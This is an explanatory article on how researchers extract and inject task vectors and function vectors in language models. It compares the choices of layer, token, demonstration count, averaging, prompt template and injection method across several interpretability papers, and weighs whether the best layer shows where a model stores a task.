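# How layer, token position, averaging and prompt template change what task vectors in language models appear to show

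## What is a task vector, and what must be chosen to extract one?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a model will usually continue with "Cairo", although nothing in the text names the task. Each worked input-output pair is a *demonstration*, and the last item, without an output, is the *query*. A few-shot prompt has demonstrations before the query. A zero-shot prompt has only the query, here "Egypt →". The same model mostly fails on this prompt, where the arrow might lead to a capital, a currency, a continent or a translation.

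In October 2023, two groups of researchers independently reported that a single vector can replace the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt. They recorded a model's activations while it processed few-shot prompts, derived one vector from them, and inserted it while the model processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains no demonstrations. The model then performed the demonstrated task, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms, or translating from French. A vector with this effect is called a *task vector*. The term was used earlier for directions in a model's weight space, but here it refers to activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt.

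Researchers have since used task vectors as evidence about in-context learning, such as by which layer a model has identified the task. Extracting a task vector requires choosing a layer, a token to read from, the number of demonstrations and prompts, and the wording of the prompt. Different choices give different vectors. Some published findings may therefore reflect these choices rather than the model, and readers need to know exactly what the procedures do to tell which findings those are.

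### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the running example, the arrow is its own token. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that both groups used in experiments, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

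No layer computes the hidden state from scratch. Each one adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads, of which GPT-J has 16 in every layer, move information between tokens. A head at the last arrow can attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo" and write something about them into the arrow's own hidden state. It can attend only to tokens at or before its own position. After the final layer the model converts the hidden state of the last token into probabilities for the next one. For "Cairo"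 to come out on top, information about the task and information about Egypt must both have reached the last arrow by then.

### Reading one hidden state and putting it elsewhere

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, began with a question from learning theory. A conventional learning algorithm takes a training set and returns parameters, and the parameters fix a function that one can apply to any new input. Does a language model do something similar when its training set is a handful of demonstrations? If so, the output $T$ of the model on demonstrations $S$ and query $x$ should split into two parts:

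$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ without regard to the query, and $f$ applies the rule in $\theta$ to the query without consulting the demonstrations. Neither kind of independence comes for free, because in an ordinary run every layer at the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt. Hendel and colleagues propose that the first $L$ layers at the arrow do the work of $\mathcal{A}$ and the remaining layers do the work of $f$. They force the separation as follows:

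1. Write a few-shot prompt that ends in a *dummy query*, an input other than the one under test: "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →".
2. Run the model and record the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Start a new run on the zero-shot prompt "Egypt →".
4. When the new run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$, let the remaining layers finish, and take the model's prediction for the next token.

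The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. If the few-shot prompt had ended in "Egypt", the recorded hidden state might already have contained "Cairo", and a correct answer in the new run would not have been evidence that the vector encodes the task. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query instead, which worked poorly. The zero-shot run separates $f$ from the demonstrations. Layers above $L$ can still attend to "Egypt" but not to any worked examples, so anything specific to capitals has to come through $\theta$. The choice of token in the arrow's place in the zero-shot prompt hardly matters, since the overwriting erases its contribution.

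*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) formally defines the same idea. The vector comes from a prompt that contains demonstrations but no test query, and it counts as successfully formed only if inserting it gives accuracy above zero-shot and close to few-shot. The definition therefore tests the vector's effect on the model's output. A hidden state from which a classifier could read the label "capitals" would fail unless inserting it also made the model name capitals.

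The layer $L$ is a free parameter. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and picked the one with the best accuracy on a development set (examples reserved for tuning). They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers (letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge) on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Averaged over the tasks, their procedure kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the models without the vector reached only 10–20%. On country to capital, GPT-J scored 0.19 with the bare zero-shot prompt, 0.72 with the vector and 0.80 with real demonstrations. For LLaMA 13B the scores were 0.17, 0.84 and 0.86, and for LLaMA 7B the vector slightly outperformed the demonstrations, 0.82 to 0.80. The averages include some weak cases. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case without error with demonstrations, but only 46% of the time with the vector.

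### Summing the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues looked for the components that bring task information to the last token. They searched only attention heads, because these move information between positions. They call the resulting vector a *function vector*.

For a task $t$ they collect a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, and average the output of every head at the last token:

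$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p_i \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p_i)$$

In the running example, this is what head $j$ of layer $\ell$ typically writes into the residual stream at the end of a capitals prompt. The prompts end in real queries rather than dummy ones, but because the queries differ, averaging should remove most of what is specific to Egypt or Peru. Averaging therefore partly serves the same purpose as a dummy query.

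Most heads have little to do with the task, and the next step ranks them. Todd and colleagues build prompts with shuffled outputs, such as "France → Lima, Japan → Oslo, Egypt →", from which the model can no longer infer the rule. They run the model on such a prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect. With $M(p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after prompt $p$,

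$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = M(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - M(\tilde p)[y]$$

Suppose the shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05, and patching one head lifts it to 0.12. The effect of that head on that prompt is 0.07. Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$, gives each head one score:

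$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\mathrm{mean}} \Big[\, \underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \Big]$$

The heads with the highest scores form a set $\mathcal{H}$. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs, and Todd and colleagues add it to the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer of another run:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

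Because the scores pool all tasks, the same heads serve for capitals and for antonyms. Only their average outputs differ from task to task.

Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 intact prompts with ten demonstrations each, and scored heads on 25 shuffled prompts for each task, using 18 tasks for GPT-J. They kept ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and more in larger models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. By default they added the vector about a third of the way up the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J. Adding it raised GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts for six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Those percentages count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they are not directly comparable with the scores of Hendel and colleagues.

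A function vector also has no single extraction layer. Its heads sit in several layers, and it makes sense to sum their outputs because they all write into the same residual stream. The "layer 9" in the recipe is only the layer where the vector is injected. In the procedure of Hendel and colleagues, one number $L$ sets both the layer the vector is read from and the layer it is written to, so "the best layer" means something different for each method.

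Todd and colleagues also describe a simpler recipe, which led them to function vectors. They average the whole hidden state of the last token at one layer over the prompts in $P_t$, then add this average at the same layer of a zero-shot run. Like the vector of Hendel and colleagues, this *layer average* is a hidden state, but it is averaged over prompts instead of extracted with a dummy query, and it is added to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it.

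### Demonstrations in a prompt, and prompts in an average

Asking how many examples went into a vector is asking two things at once. The demonstration count $k$ is the number of worked pairs inside one prompt. The prompt count $N$ is the number of separate prompts whose vectors the researcher averages:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_L(p_i), \qquad \text{each } p_i \text{ containing } k \text{ demonstrations}$$

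Raising $k$ gives the model's heads more pairs to attend to in a single run, whereas raising $N$ only adds runs to the average that the researcher computes afterwards from the hidden states. With $k = 10$ and $N = 100$, the prompts behind a function vector contain 1,000 demonstrations in total. The capitals dataset of Todd and colleagues has only 197 pairs, so pairs must repeat, and no prompt contains more than ten of them. The notation differs in the formulas of Todd and colleagues, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in a prompt and $|P_t|$ is the number of prompts.

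Hendel and colleagues use $N = 1$, so each choice of demonstrations and dummy query yields its own vector. For one analysis they generated 50 vectors per task, but they compared these rather than averaging them. Their paper does not state $k$. The best evidence for it comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested both methods on up to 36 models. It extracts task vectors with five demonstrations and describes zero and five as the default counts in the original implementation.

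*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is less clear about how many prompts and demonstrations it uses. It applies the term "function vector" to something simpler than the original, with no selection of attention heads: the mean hidden state with demonstrations minus the mean hidden state without them, both at the final token. The first mean uses "15 correct ICL demonstrations" and the second uses 15 zero-shot prompts. The matching numbers suggest 15 prompts ($N = 15$) with an unspecified number of demonstrations in each ($k$), but the wording could also describe a single prompt with 15 demonstrations ($k = 15$).

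### Putting the vector in

Da Silva and colleagues write both ways of injecting a vector $v$ as one equation:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Replacing the hidden state ($\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 1$) discards everything the zero-shot run had computed at that position, including any information about "Egypt" already present at the arrow. It substitutes the whole recorded state, including any traces of the dummy query and the formatting. Adding ($\alpha = 1$) keeps the existing state, so the strength $\lambda$ must also be chosen. The sum of a few heads' outputs can have a small norm compared with the hidden state it is added to, so Da Silva and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 64 for function vectors. Nadaf tried 0.5 to 5.

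### The template decides the last token

Hendel and colleagues write their prompts with arrows, while Todd and colleagues put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, on separate lines. Both groups take their vectors from the last token before the answer, which is an arrow in the first case and a colon in the second. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which inserts task vectors into Llama-3 8B, ends some queries with an equals sign. Nadaf uses eight templates for every task, including "The opposite of {X} is", where the final token is an ordinary word. Changing the template therefore tends to change the token the vector is taken from, and whether a vector still works after such a change has to be tested.

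Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, combine the two original methods. They keep Hendel and colleagues' dummy query and replacement step, but write prompts in the "Q:" and "A:" format and read the vector from the final colon. They choose the layer separately for each task, using 50 queries with $k = 8$ and testing only every third layer in most of their Gemma 3 models and every sixth in the largest. They then keep that layer fixed and vary $k$ from 0 to 32.

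Set side by side, these five studies contain seven recipes. "Unstated" marks a setting that the main text leaves out.

| Recipe | Models | Layer | Token | k | N | Template | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 7B–30B, GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B–12B | Best on development set | Last arrow, after dummy query | Unstated | 1 | Arrow | Replace |
| Todd and colleagues, function vector | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 7B–70B | Heads from several layers; inject about one third up | Last | 10 | 100 | Q: / A: | Add |
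| Todd and colleagues, layer average | GPT-J | Read and inject at the same layer | Last | As above | As above | Q: / A: | Add |
| Da Silva and colleagues, task vector | Up to 36 models, 1.5B–70B | Search over all layers | Last | 5 | 1 | Unstated | Replace |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vector | Up to 36 models, 1.5B–70B | Search over all injection layers | Last | 10 | Unstated | Unstated | Add, strength 0.5–64 |
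| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B–27B, Qwen3 4B–14B | Best for each task at k = 8 | Last colon, after dummy query | 0–32 | 1 | Q: / A: | Replace |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, 7B–9B | Search over all layers | Last | Unclear | Probably 15 | Eight per task | Add, strength 0.5–5 |

No two rows match. The closest pair is the task vector of Hendel and colleagues and its re-test by Da Silva and colleagues, who used the original implementation but handled the layer differently. Hendel and colleagues tune the layer on reserved examples, whereas Da Silva and colleagues apply the vector at every layer and report both the peak and the mean. All seven read from the last token, but this is also a convention. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions later work that combines hidden states from several layers and from several arrows in the same prompt, so the resulting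 vector has no single layer or token.

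## Is the best layer always a middle layer?

In most of these recipes, the researcher chooses the layer by search. They read a vector after layer 1, inject it at layer 1 of a zero-shot run and measure accuracy, then repeat this for each later layer. This gives a curve of accuracy against layer, which papers on task vectors usually summarize by saying that middle layers work best.

The models differ in depth, so checking that summary requires a common scale. *Relative depth* is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 8 of 32 is at 0.25. Papers rarely define the middle. A broad definition is the middle third, from 0.33 to 0.67, and a strict one is the middle fifth, from 0.4 to 0.6. Layer numbering also starts at 0 in some papers and at 1 in others, which shifts a peak by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model.

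### Why both ends of the curve fail

Part of the result follows from the procedure. Suppose the few-shot prompt ends in the dummy query "Peru →" and the zero-shot prompt is "Egypt →". Before the first layer, the arrow's hidden state encodes only the arrow, which is the same in both prompts, so replacing one state with the other leaves the score the same as without a vector. After the last layer, the few-shot hidden state already encodes a prediction, "Lima". No layers remain to add information from "Egypt", so the model outputs "Lima" for the zero-shot prompt too.

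A vector that works at all therefore has to come from a layer between the first and the last, and the curve has to rise and then fall. Finding a peak at an "intermediate" layer in this broad sense would be no discovery, but the sweep can show where the peak lies and how wide it is.

Adding a vector restricts the use of late layers less than replacing the hidden state does. The zero-shot run keeps whatever it has already computed about Egypt, so a late injection can still shift the model towards an answer it has partly computed. The two methods may therefore work best at different layers, even in the same model on the same task.

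### One layer number, several depths

Hendel and colleagues swept the layers of all seven of their models and averaged the curves over 18 tasks. The three LLaMA models peaked at a similar intermediate layer although they differ in size and depth, and the curves for GPT-J and Pythia looked much alike. Later papers describe this as a finding about middle layers. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* places these vectors at approximately the middle layers, and Li and colleagues cite the finding as agreeing with their own.

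However, similar layer numbers can mean different relative depths in models of different sizes. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, LLaMA 13B has 40 and LLaMA 30B has 60. Suppose all three peaked at layer 14. Their relative depths would be 0.44, 0.35 and 0.23. The 7B model would peak in the middle on any reading, the 13B model only on the generous one, and the 30B model would peak in its first quarter. The 30B model would have to peak at about layer 26 to match the 7B model's relative depth, and at layer 20 just to enter the middle third.

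If the best layer has the same number in models of different depths, this suggests that working out a task from a few pairs takes a roughly fixed number of layers, and a deeper model has more left over afterwards. A constant relative depth would instead suggest that a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. Hendel and colleagues' description of their finding favors the first account, whereas the phrase "middle layers" suggests the second. Three models from one family are weak evidence for either, and "similar" could include a difference of several layers.

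### Three best layers for one model

Comparing studies of a single model avoids this problem. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on tasks far more varied than capitals and antonyms. They built their dataset of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs, and used two Qwen models to write at least 30 input-output pairs for each instruction. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, such as rewriting a sentence to include a hyperbole, so a language model scored each response from 0 to 10 for correctness. Each prompt contained seven demonstrations, and the task vector replaced the hidden state at the final arrow.

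On a random subset of 1,000 tasks, the average mark peaked at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47. This is the strongest support for the usual claim that middle layers work best, because the peak appears with free-form text and a different kind of scoring. Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers, mostly with one correct solution. The peak is modest, though, with averages ranging from about 1.6 to 2.8 marks out of ten across layers.

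The average also hides tasks that have no best layer. When Tikhonov and colleagues grouped tasks by the first word of the instruction, "convert", "classify" and "analyze" tasks improved markedly at layer 15, while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored about the same at every layer. Scores can be flat because the vector never helps, or because the model scores the same with the input alone. In both cases, the task doesn't affect where the average peaks.

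Tikhonov and colleagues used layer 15 for the rest of their experiments. That choice is harmless for a task with similar results across layers, but it would make the vector look weaker than it is for a task that peaks elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues found evidence of such tasks in the same model. They put 60 demonstrations in each prompt, averaged the hidden state of the last token over 100 prompts, and tested each layer's average on 100 new queries. They chose layer 14 for three tasks on a pair of numbers (copy the first, copy the second, add them) and layer 19 for translating a two-digit number into French, German or Italian.

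These layers have relative depths of 0.44 and 0.59, so both count as middle even on the strict reading, but they are five layers apart in the same model under the same search procedure. Layer 15 is close to the best choice for copying and adding, but four layers too early for translation. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how steeply the translation curve falls, and Xiong and colleagues report only the best layer. They also list one layer for each group of three tasks, although their formula selects a layer for each task separately, so there may be smaller differences within the groups.

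### A search that skips layers

Li and colleagues find that middle layers work best at every size of Gemma 3 they tested, and their main findings replicate in Qwen3. The best layer sometimes differs between tasks, but they tested only every third layer, or every sixth in the 27B model (layers 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 and so on, counting from 0), so they could miss small differences.

In some Gemma 3 layers, attention covers only nearby tokens, and in others it covers the whole context. The grid for the 27B model is widely spaced because it includes only the full-context layers, while the finer grid for the smaller models includes both kinds. In the 27B model, layer 29 was most often the best. The nearest layers tested were 23 and 35, so the true peak could lie anywhere from 24 to 34. This is precise enough to say that a vector works best somewhere in the middle, but two tasks with peaks five layers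 apart, like those of Xiong and colleagues, could easily have the same best layer on this grid.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the best layer depends on the number of demonstrations. On a subset of tasks, they let the layer vary with that number, and the results were very similar to those with a fixed layer. More demonstrations make the vector work better, but apparently don't change the best layer enough to matter.

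### The case for early layers

Nadaf disagrees with the usual summary that middle layers work best. According to the paper's abstract, steering works best at layers 2 to 8. These layers are early in the network, at a relative depth of 0.06 to 0.25 in the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models and 0.05 to 0.19 in the 42-layer Gemma-2 models.

Nadaf's difference of means uses 15 few-shot prompts ($N = 15$) with five demonstrations each ($k = 5$), according to an appendix. Nadaf extracts a separate vector for each template, adds it at the layer it came from, and keeps the best combination of layer and strength. Compared with the peaks for Llama-3-8B, the averages of these best layers look less early than the abstract suggests.

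| Source | Model | Task | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Country to capital | 5.2 of 32 | 0.16 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B | Country to capital | 6.5 of 32 | 0.20 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B | Plural | 8.0 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B | Antonym | 11.0 of 32 | 0.34 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean over tasks | 11.4 of 32 | 0.36 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Mean over tasks | 11.5 of 32 | 0.36 |
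| Nadaf | Mistral 7B | Mean over tasks | 13.2 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Past tense | 13.8 of 32 | 0.43 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Copying and adding numbers | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Tikhonov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Average over 1,000 tasks | 15 of 32 | 0.47 |
| Nadaf | Gemma-2-9B | Mean over tasks | 21.3 of 42 | 0.51 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Translating numbers | 19 of 32 | 0.59 |

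Only capitals and plurals fall within the range of layers 2 to 8. Antonyms are at the lower edge of the middle third, and past tense is in the middle even on the strict reading. The means over tasks are above layer 8 in every model family, and the Gemma-2 mean is almost exactly halfway up the model. In the base Llama model, capitals, plurals and antonyms are all below the mean of 11.4, so the other tasks in that mean must average more than 12. The range of 2 to 8 also appears in the caption of a plot of four of the twelve tasks, and it may describe those curves well even though the paper's averages fall outside it.

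The remaining exception is the capitals task, where middle layers don't work best with this method. Accuracy peaks at early layers in both Llama models, and the best single result, 88%, comes from injecting a vector at layer 4 with one template.

The method may explain part of the gap. Every template in Nadaf's study names its task, as in "The capital of {X} is". Even a zero-shot prompt therefore contains the word "capital", whereas "Egypt →" doesn't specify the task. Nadaf's vector may therefore provide less information about which task to perform and more about answering directly with a single word. Nadaf also adds the vector to the hidden state instead of replacing the hidden state with it. None of these studies compares the best layers for Nadaf's method and the usual one on the same model, tasks and prompts, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

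The average best layer can also mislead. A mean of 11 over eight templates could come from eight best layers near 11, or from four at layer 4 and four at layer 18. When a vector fails, the best layer is close to arbitrary. For example, with the template "{X}'s capital city is", the base Llama model never exceeds 22%. Several layers may also tie when a vector succeeds completely, and a search that keeps the first layer to reach the top score will report the earliest of them. In the same model, the plural vector reaches 100% on six of eight templates.

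With these reservations, the table roughly shows what moves the peak. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, has little effect, since the mean peak layer in Llama only goes from 11.4 to 11.5. The model family matters more, with the mean peak at 0.51 of the model's depth in Gemma-2 and 0.36 in Llama. The task matters most, since the peak in the instruction-tuned Llama moves from 0.16 for capitals to 0.43 for past tense.

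### Small transformers trained from scratch

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trains small models from scratch on synthetic tasks to vary the number of layers while keeping everything else fixed, which researchers cannot do with a pretrained language model. The main task is linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden list of weights $w$, and every demonstration is an input $x$ followed by the output $y = w^\top x$. The model has to infer $w$ from the demonstrations to predict the output for a new input. The default model has three layers, four attention heads in each, and hidden states of 64 numbers.

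The prompt layout differs from the usual one. A special token $z$ opens the prompt, and nothing separates an input from its output:

$$[z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{test}}]$$

The vector comes from the hidden state of an output token $y_i$, and in the zero-shot run it replaces $z$ in front of the test input. Task vectors formed only with this layout. A model trained with a separate token between input and output, like the arrow of Hendel and colleagues, showed no sign of task encoding. The paper's proposed explanation is that a pretrained model has learned what an arrow means and summarizes the task there, while for a model trained from scratch the extra token is filler.

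In the three-layer model, injecting the vector lowers the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Hidden states from three different regression functions begin to separate into clusters at the output of layer 2, though these still overlap. Layer 2 is at a relative depth of 0.67, but it is also the next-to-last layer.

This is not evidence for late layers, because a three-layer model has no layer at half depth. The test input comes after $z$, so it can get task information only by attending to $z$ in a layer after the injection. A vector injected after the last layer therefore has no effect, which leaves only layers 1 and 2, at relative depths of 0.33 and 0.67.

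The same paper varies the depth from three to eight layers and the number of weights from four to nine. Vectors are strongest and most stable with three to five layers and four to seven weights. In deeper models, the best single layer yields a less distinct vector. The vector becomes clearest around the point where further demonstrations stop reducing the model's ordinary in-context error, and it tends to weaken after that.

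The paper interprets the result as a sign that deeper models distribute the task information across layers, so they represent the task but no single layer holds enough of it to be the best one. The paper also suggests that a deeper model may be able to approximate the least-squares solution, the standard formula for fitting such weights, directly in one forward pass. The model would then rely less on a summary computed at earlier tokens, and there would be less of a task vector to find at any layer. A weak result at every layer is consistent with both explanations.

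Training can also determine where the task vector forms. The paper adds a term to the training objective, the *task vector prompting loss*, which rewards the model for solving the task from a vector injected at a chosen place. The resulting vectors work about as well as real demonstrations, and the model's ordinary in-context learning stays comparable to that of a normally trained model. So the transformer architecture does not force task information into the middle layers. Pretrained language models were trained without this term, and their peaks are a by-product of learning to predict text. Models trained differently could well have peaks elsewhere.

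### An average, a plateau or a sharp peak

Accuracy averaged over tasks can peak at the middle layers even when no single task's curve does. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, a task vector for naming capital cities gives 90% accuracy at every layer from 4 to 16 and 10% elsewhere. A translation vector does the same from layer 12 to layer 24. The average of the two curves is 50% from layer 4 to 11, 90% from layer 12 to 16, and 50% from layer 17 to 24. The average peaks at layers 12 to 16 only because the two plateaus overlap there, and each task does equally well across 13 layers.

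Averaging the best layers, as Nadaf does, can also mislead. If capitals worked only at layer 5 and translation only at layer 21, the mean best layer would be 13, a middle layer at which neither vector works. The problem would be visible in the averaged accuracy curve, which would have two peaks.

"Middle layers matter" can thus mean that a middle layer is a good choice when one layer has to serve a whole collection of tasks. The results of Tikhonov and colleagues support this for Llama-3-8B, and those of Hendel and colleagues support it for LLaMA 7B and, less clearly, for the 60-layer model. This is useful for extracting vectors without searching over layers, but it doesn't establish which layer is best for a given task.

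The phrase can also mean that, for each task, many layers around the middle work about equally well. In that case, testing only every third or sixth layer would lose little, as would using layer 15 for every task, and the gap between layers 14 and 19 in the results of Xiong and colleagues might be mostly noise. With 100 test queries, a layer can score highest by only one or two correct answers, so a best layer chosen from 32 noisy scores may be due to chance.

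The strongest claim is that each task has a sharp peak, meaning its vector works at one layer and fails a few layers away. A five-layer difference between copying and translating would be evidence about how the model handles the two tasks only if the peaks were that sharp. Even then, a same-layer sweep changes both the layer where the vector is read and the layer where it is injected, so a sharp drop could come from either change.

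The best layer alone doesn't show how many other layers work nearly as well. It would help to report a width for each task, such as the range of layers that reach at least 90% of the best accuracy. Layer 14 could be the best layer in a range of 6 to 20 or in a range of 13 to 15, and these ranges would support very different conclusions about the model.

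## Does the best layer show where the task is stored?

A same-layer sweep changes the *extraction layer*, where the researcher reads the vector, and the *injection layer*, where the researcher puts it into another run, together, so even a complete accuracy curve for every task can't separate their effects. The layer with the highest accuracy, which Xiong and colleagues call the "task vector layer", is the one at which reading and injecting work best together, and not necessarily the one where the model stores the task.

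$A(e, i)$ is the accuracy of a vector read after layer $e$ and injected after layer $i$. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of $e$ and $i$, and a same-layer sweep measures only the 32 where $e = i$.

### Gathering the task and applying it

Task vectors fail at the two ends of the curve for different reasons. In the early layers, the model has not yet moved the task information from the demonstrations to the last arrow, so a vector read there will fail wherever the researcher injects it. Near the top of the network, too few layers remain to combine the task with "Egypt", so even a complete vector fails when injected there.

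A rough model multiplies the two:

$$A(L, L) \approx g(L)\, u(L)$$

Here $g(L)$ is how much of the task information has accumulated at the arrow by layer $L$, and $u(L)$ is how well the layers above $L$ can apply a complete vector. As depth increases, $g$ rises and $u$ falls. If both curves are smooth, the peak lies where $g'/g = -u'/u$, which is where the proportional gain in $g$ from one more layer equals the proportional loss in $u$.

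Suppose the activation at the arrow token contains the whole task from layer 10 onwards, and the model can use a vector injected at layer 18 or earlier. The sweep then succeeds from layer 10 to layer 18, with its center at layer 14. In a second model that can use a vector injected as late as layer 26, the center moves to layer 18, even though the task is available from layer 10 in both models.

The rough model leaves out two complications. A few-shot state read late also contains the answer to the dummy query, such as "Lima", which can make late extraction fail. Layers may also encode the same information differently, so a vector read at layer 20 could fail at layer 8 even if it contains the task. Testing every pair of extraction layer $e$ and injection layer $i$ would reveal much of this. If vectors read at layers 10 to 25 all worked when injected at layer 12, the task would be readable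 far above the peak of the same-layer sweep.

### Moving only the injection layer

Todd and colleagues come closest to separating the two layers. Their function vector is a fixed sum of attention head outputs, so they can inject the same vector at each layer in turn. The task information in the vector then stays constant, and the shape of the curve depends only on the injection.

The vector works best at early and middle layers and has almost no effect at late ones. Accuracy drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The largest models show the strongest effects and the steepest drop.

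Their default injection depth of about one third, which they found to work well in practice, means layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Same-layer sweeps of Llama-3-8B peak later, at 0.44 to 0.59 of the way through the model. The rough model predicts a difference in this direction. A finished vector can be injected early, which leaves many layers to apply it, whereas a same-layer sweep only works once the arrow token's state contains the task. The models and tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

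The drop also depends on the task. For tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the last item of a list, GPT-J's accuracy stays fairly flat across the layers where the function vector is added. Selecting a word from the prompt may take fewer layers than recalling a fact or a translation, so adding the vector at a later layer could still work.

The function vector has the same length at every layer, but hidden states do not, so the vector's relative size also changes along the curve. Some of the late collapse could therefore come from the vector being too small relative to the hidden state. A sweep that scaled the vector to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length at each layer would test this.

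### Where the selected heads sit

"Middle layers" can also mean the layers containing the heads that supply the function vector. These heads write task information into the last token, while the other two meanings refer to where the researcher reads a finished state and where the researcher injects one. On few-shot prompts, the heads attend most strongly to the output tokens of the demonstrations, "Paris" and "Tokyo" in the running example.

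In GPT-J, the ten selected heads cluster in the early-middle layers. In GPT-NeoX, the strongest heads lie between layers 10 and 20 of 44, a relative depth of 0.23 to 0.45, and in the Llama 2 models they lie closer to the middle. These ranges include or border the default injection layer, so it is easy to treat the location of the heads and the choice of injection layer as the same finding.

The injection layer can be far from the layers where the heads write, though. The ten GPT-J heads include one each in layers 8, 12 and 24. The researchers inject the sum at layer 9, so part of the vector enters the zero-shot run 15 layers before the model would normally write it. The head in layer 24 writes at a depth where injecting the whole function vector has almost no effect. In an ordinary run, it may act more directly on the output words than the earlier heads do.

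To test whether it matters where the heads' outputs are added, Todd and colleagues added each head's average output at its own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer. On zero-shot prompts, this matched the function vector on most of six tasks, did worse on English to French and did better on past tense. The ten outputs therefore produce the task about equally well whether they are added at one layer or several. A successful injection at layer 9 doesn't show that any single layer holds the complete task vector in the model's own computation.

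### Training a vector for each layer

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, skip the extraction. They choose an injection layer, add a vector $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state there, and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The training minimizes

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a zero-shot query and $y$ its correct answer. They train a separate vector for every layer. Since the vector no longer depends on what the model has gathered by that layer, the accuracy curve approximates $u(L)$, the best that any single added vector can do from there.

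The trained vectors are compared with a function vector and a hidden state in the style of Hendel and colleagues, both taken from prompts with eight demonstrations. The seven datasets cover capitals, antonyms, capitalization and four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the trained vectors average 83.5%, the hidden state 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%. Ordinary few-shot prompting scores slightly under 80%.

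So the 16 layers above the middle can apply these tasks very well when given the right vector. The extracted vectors reach less than half of the achievable accuracy at the middle layer. Since enough layers remain to apply the task, the vectors themselves must be incomplete, mixed with other information or badly scaled. Part of the gap comes from the extra supervision used to train the better vectors. For antonyms, the method uses 240 labeled examples for training and 160 for validation.

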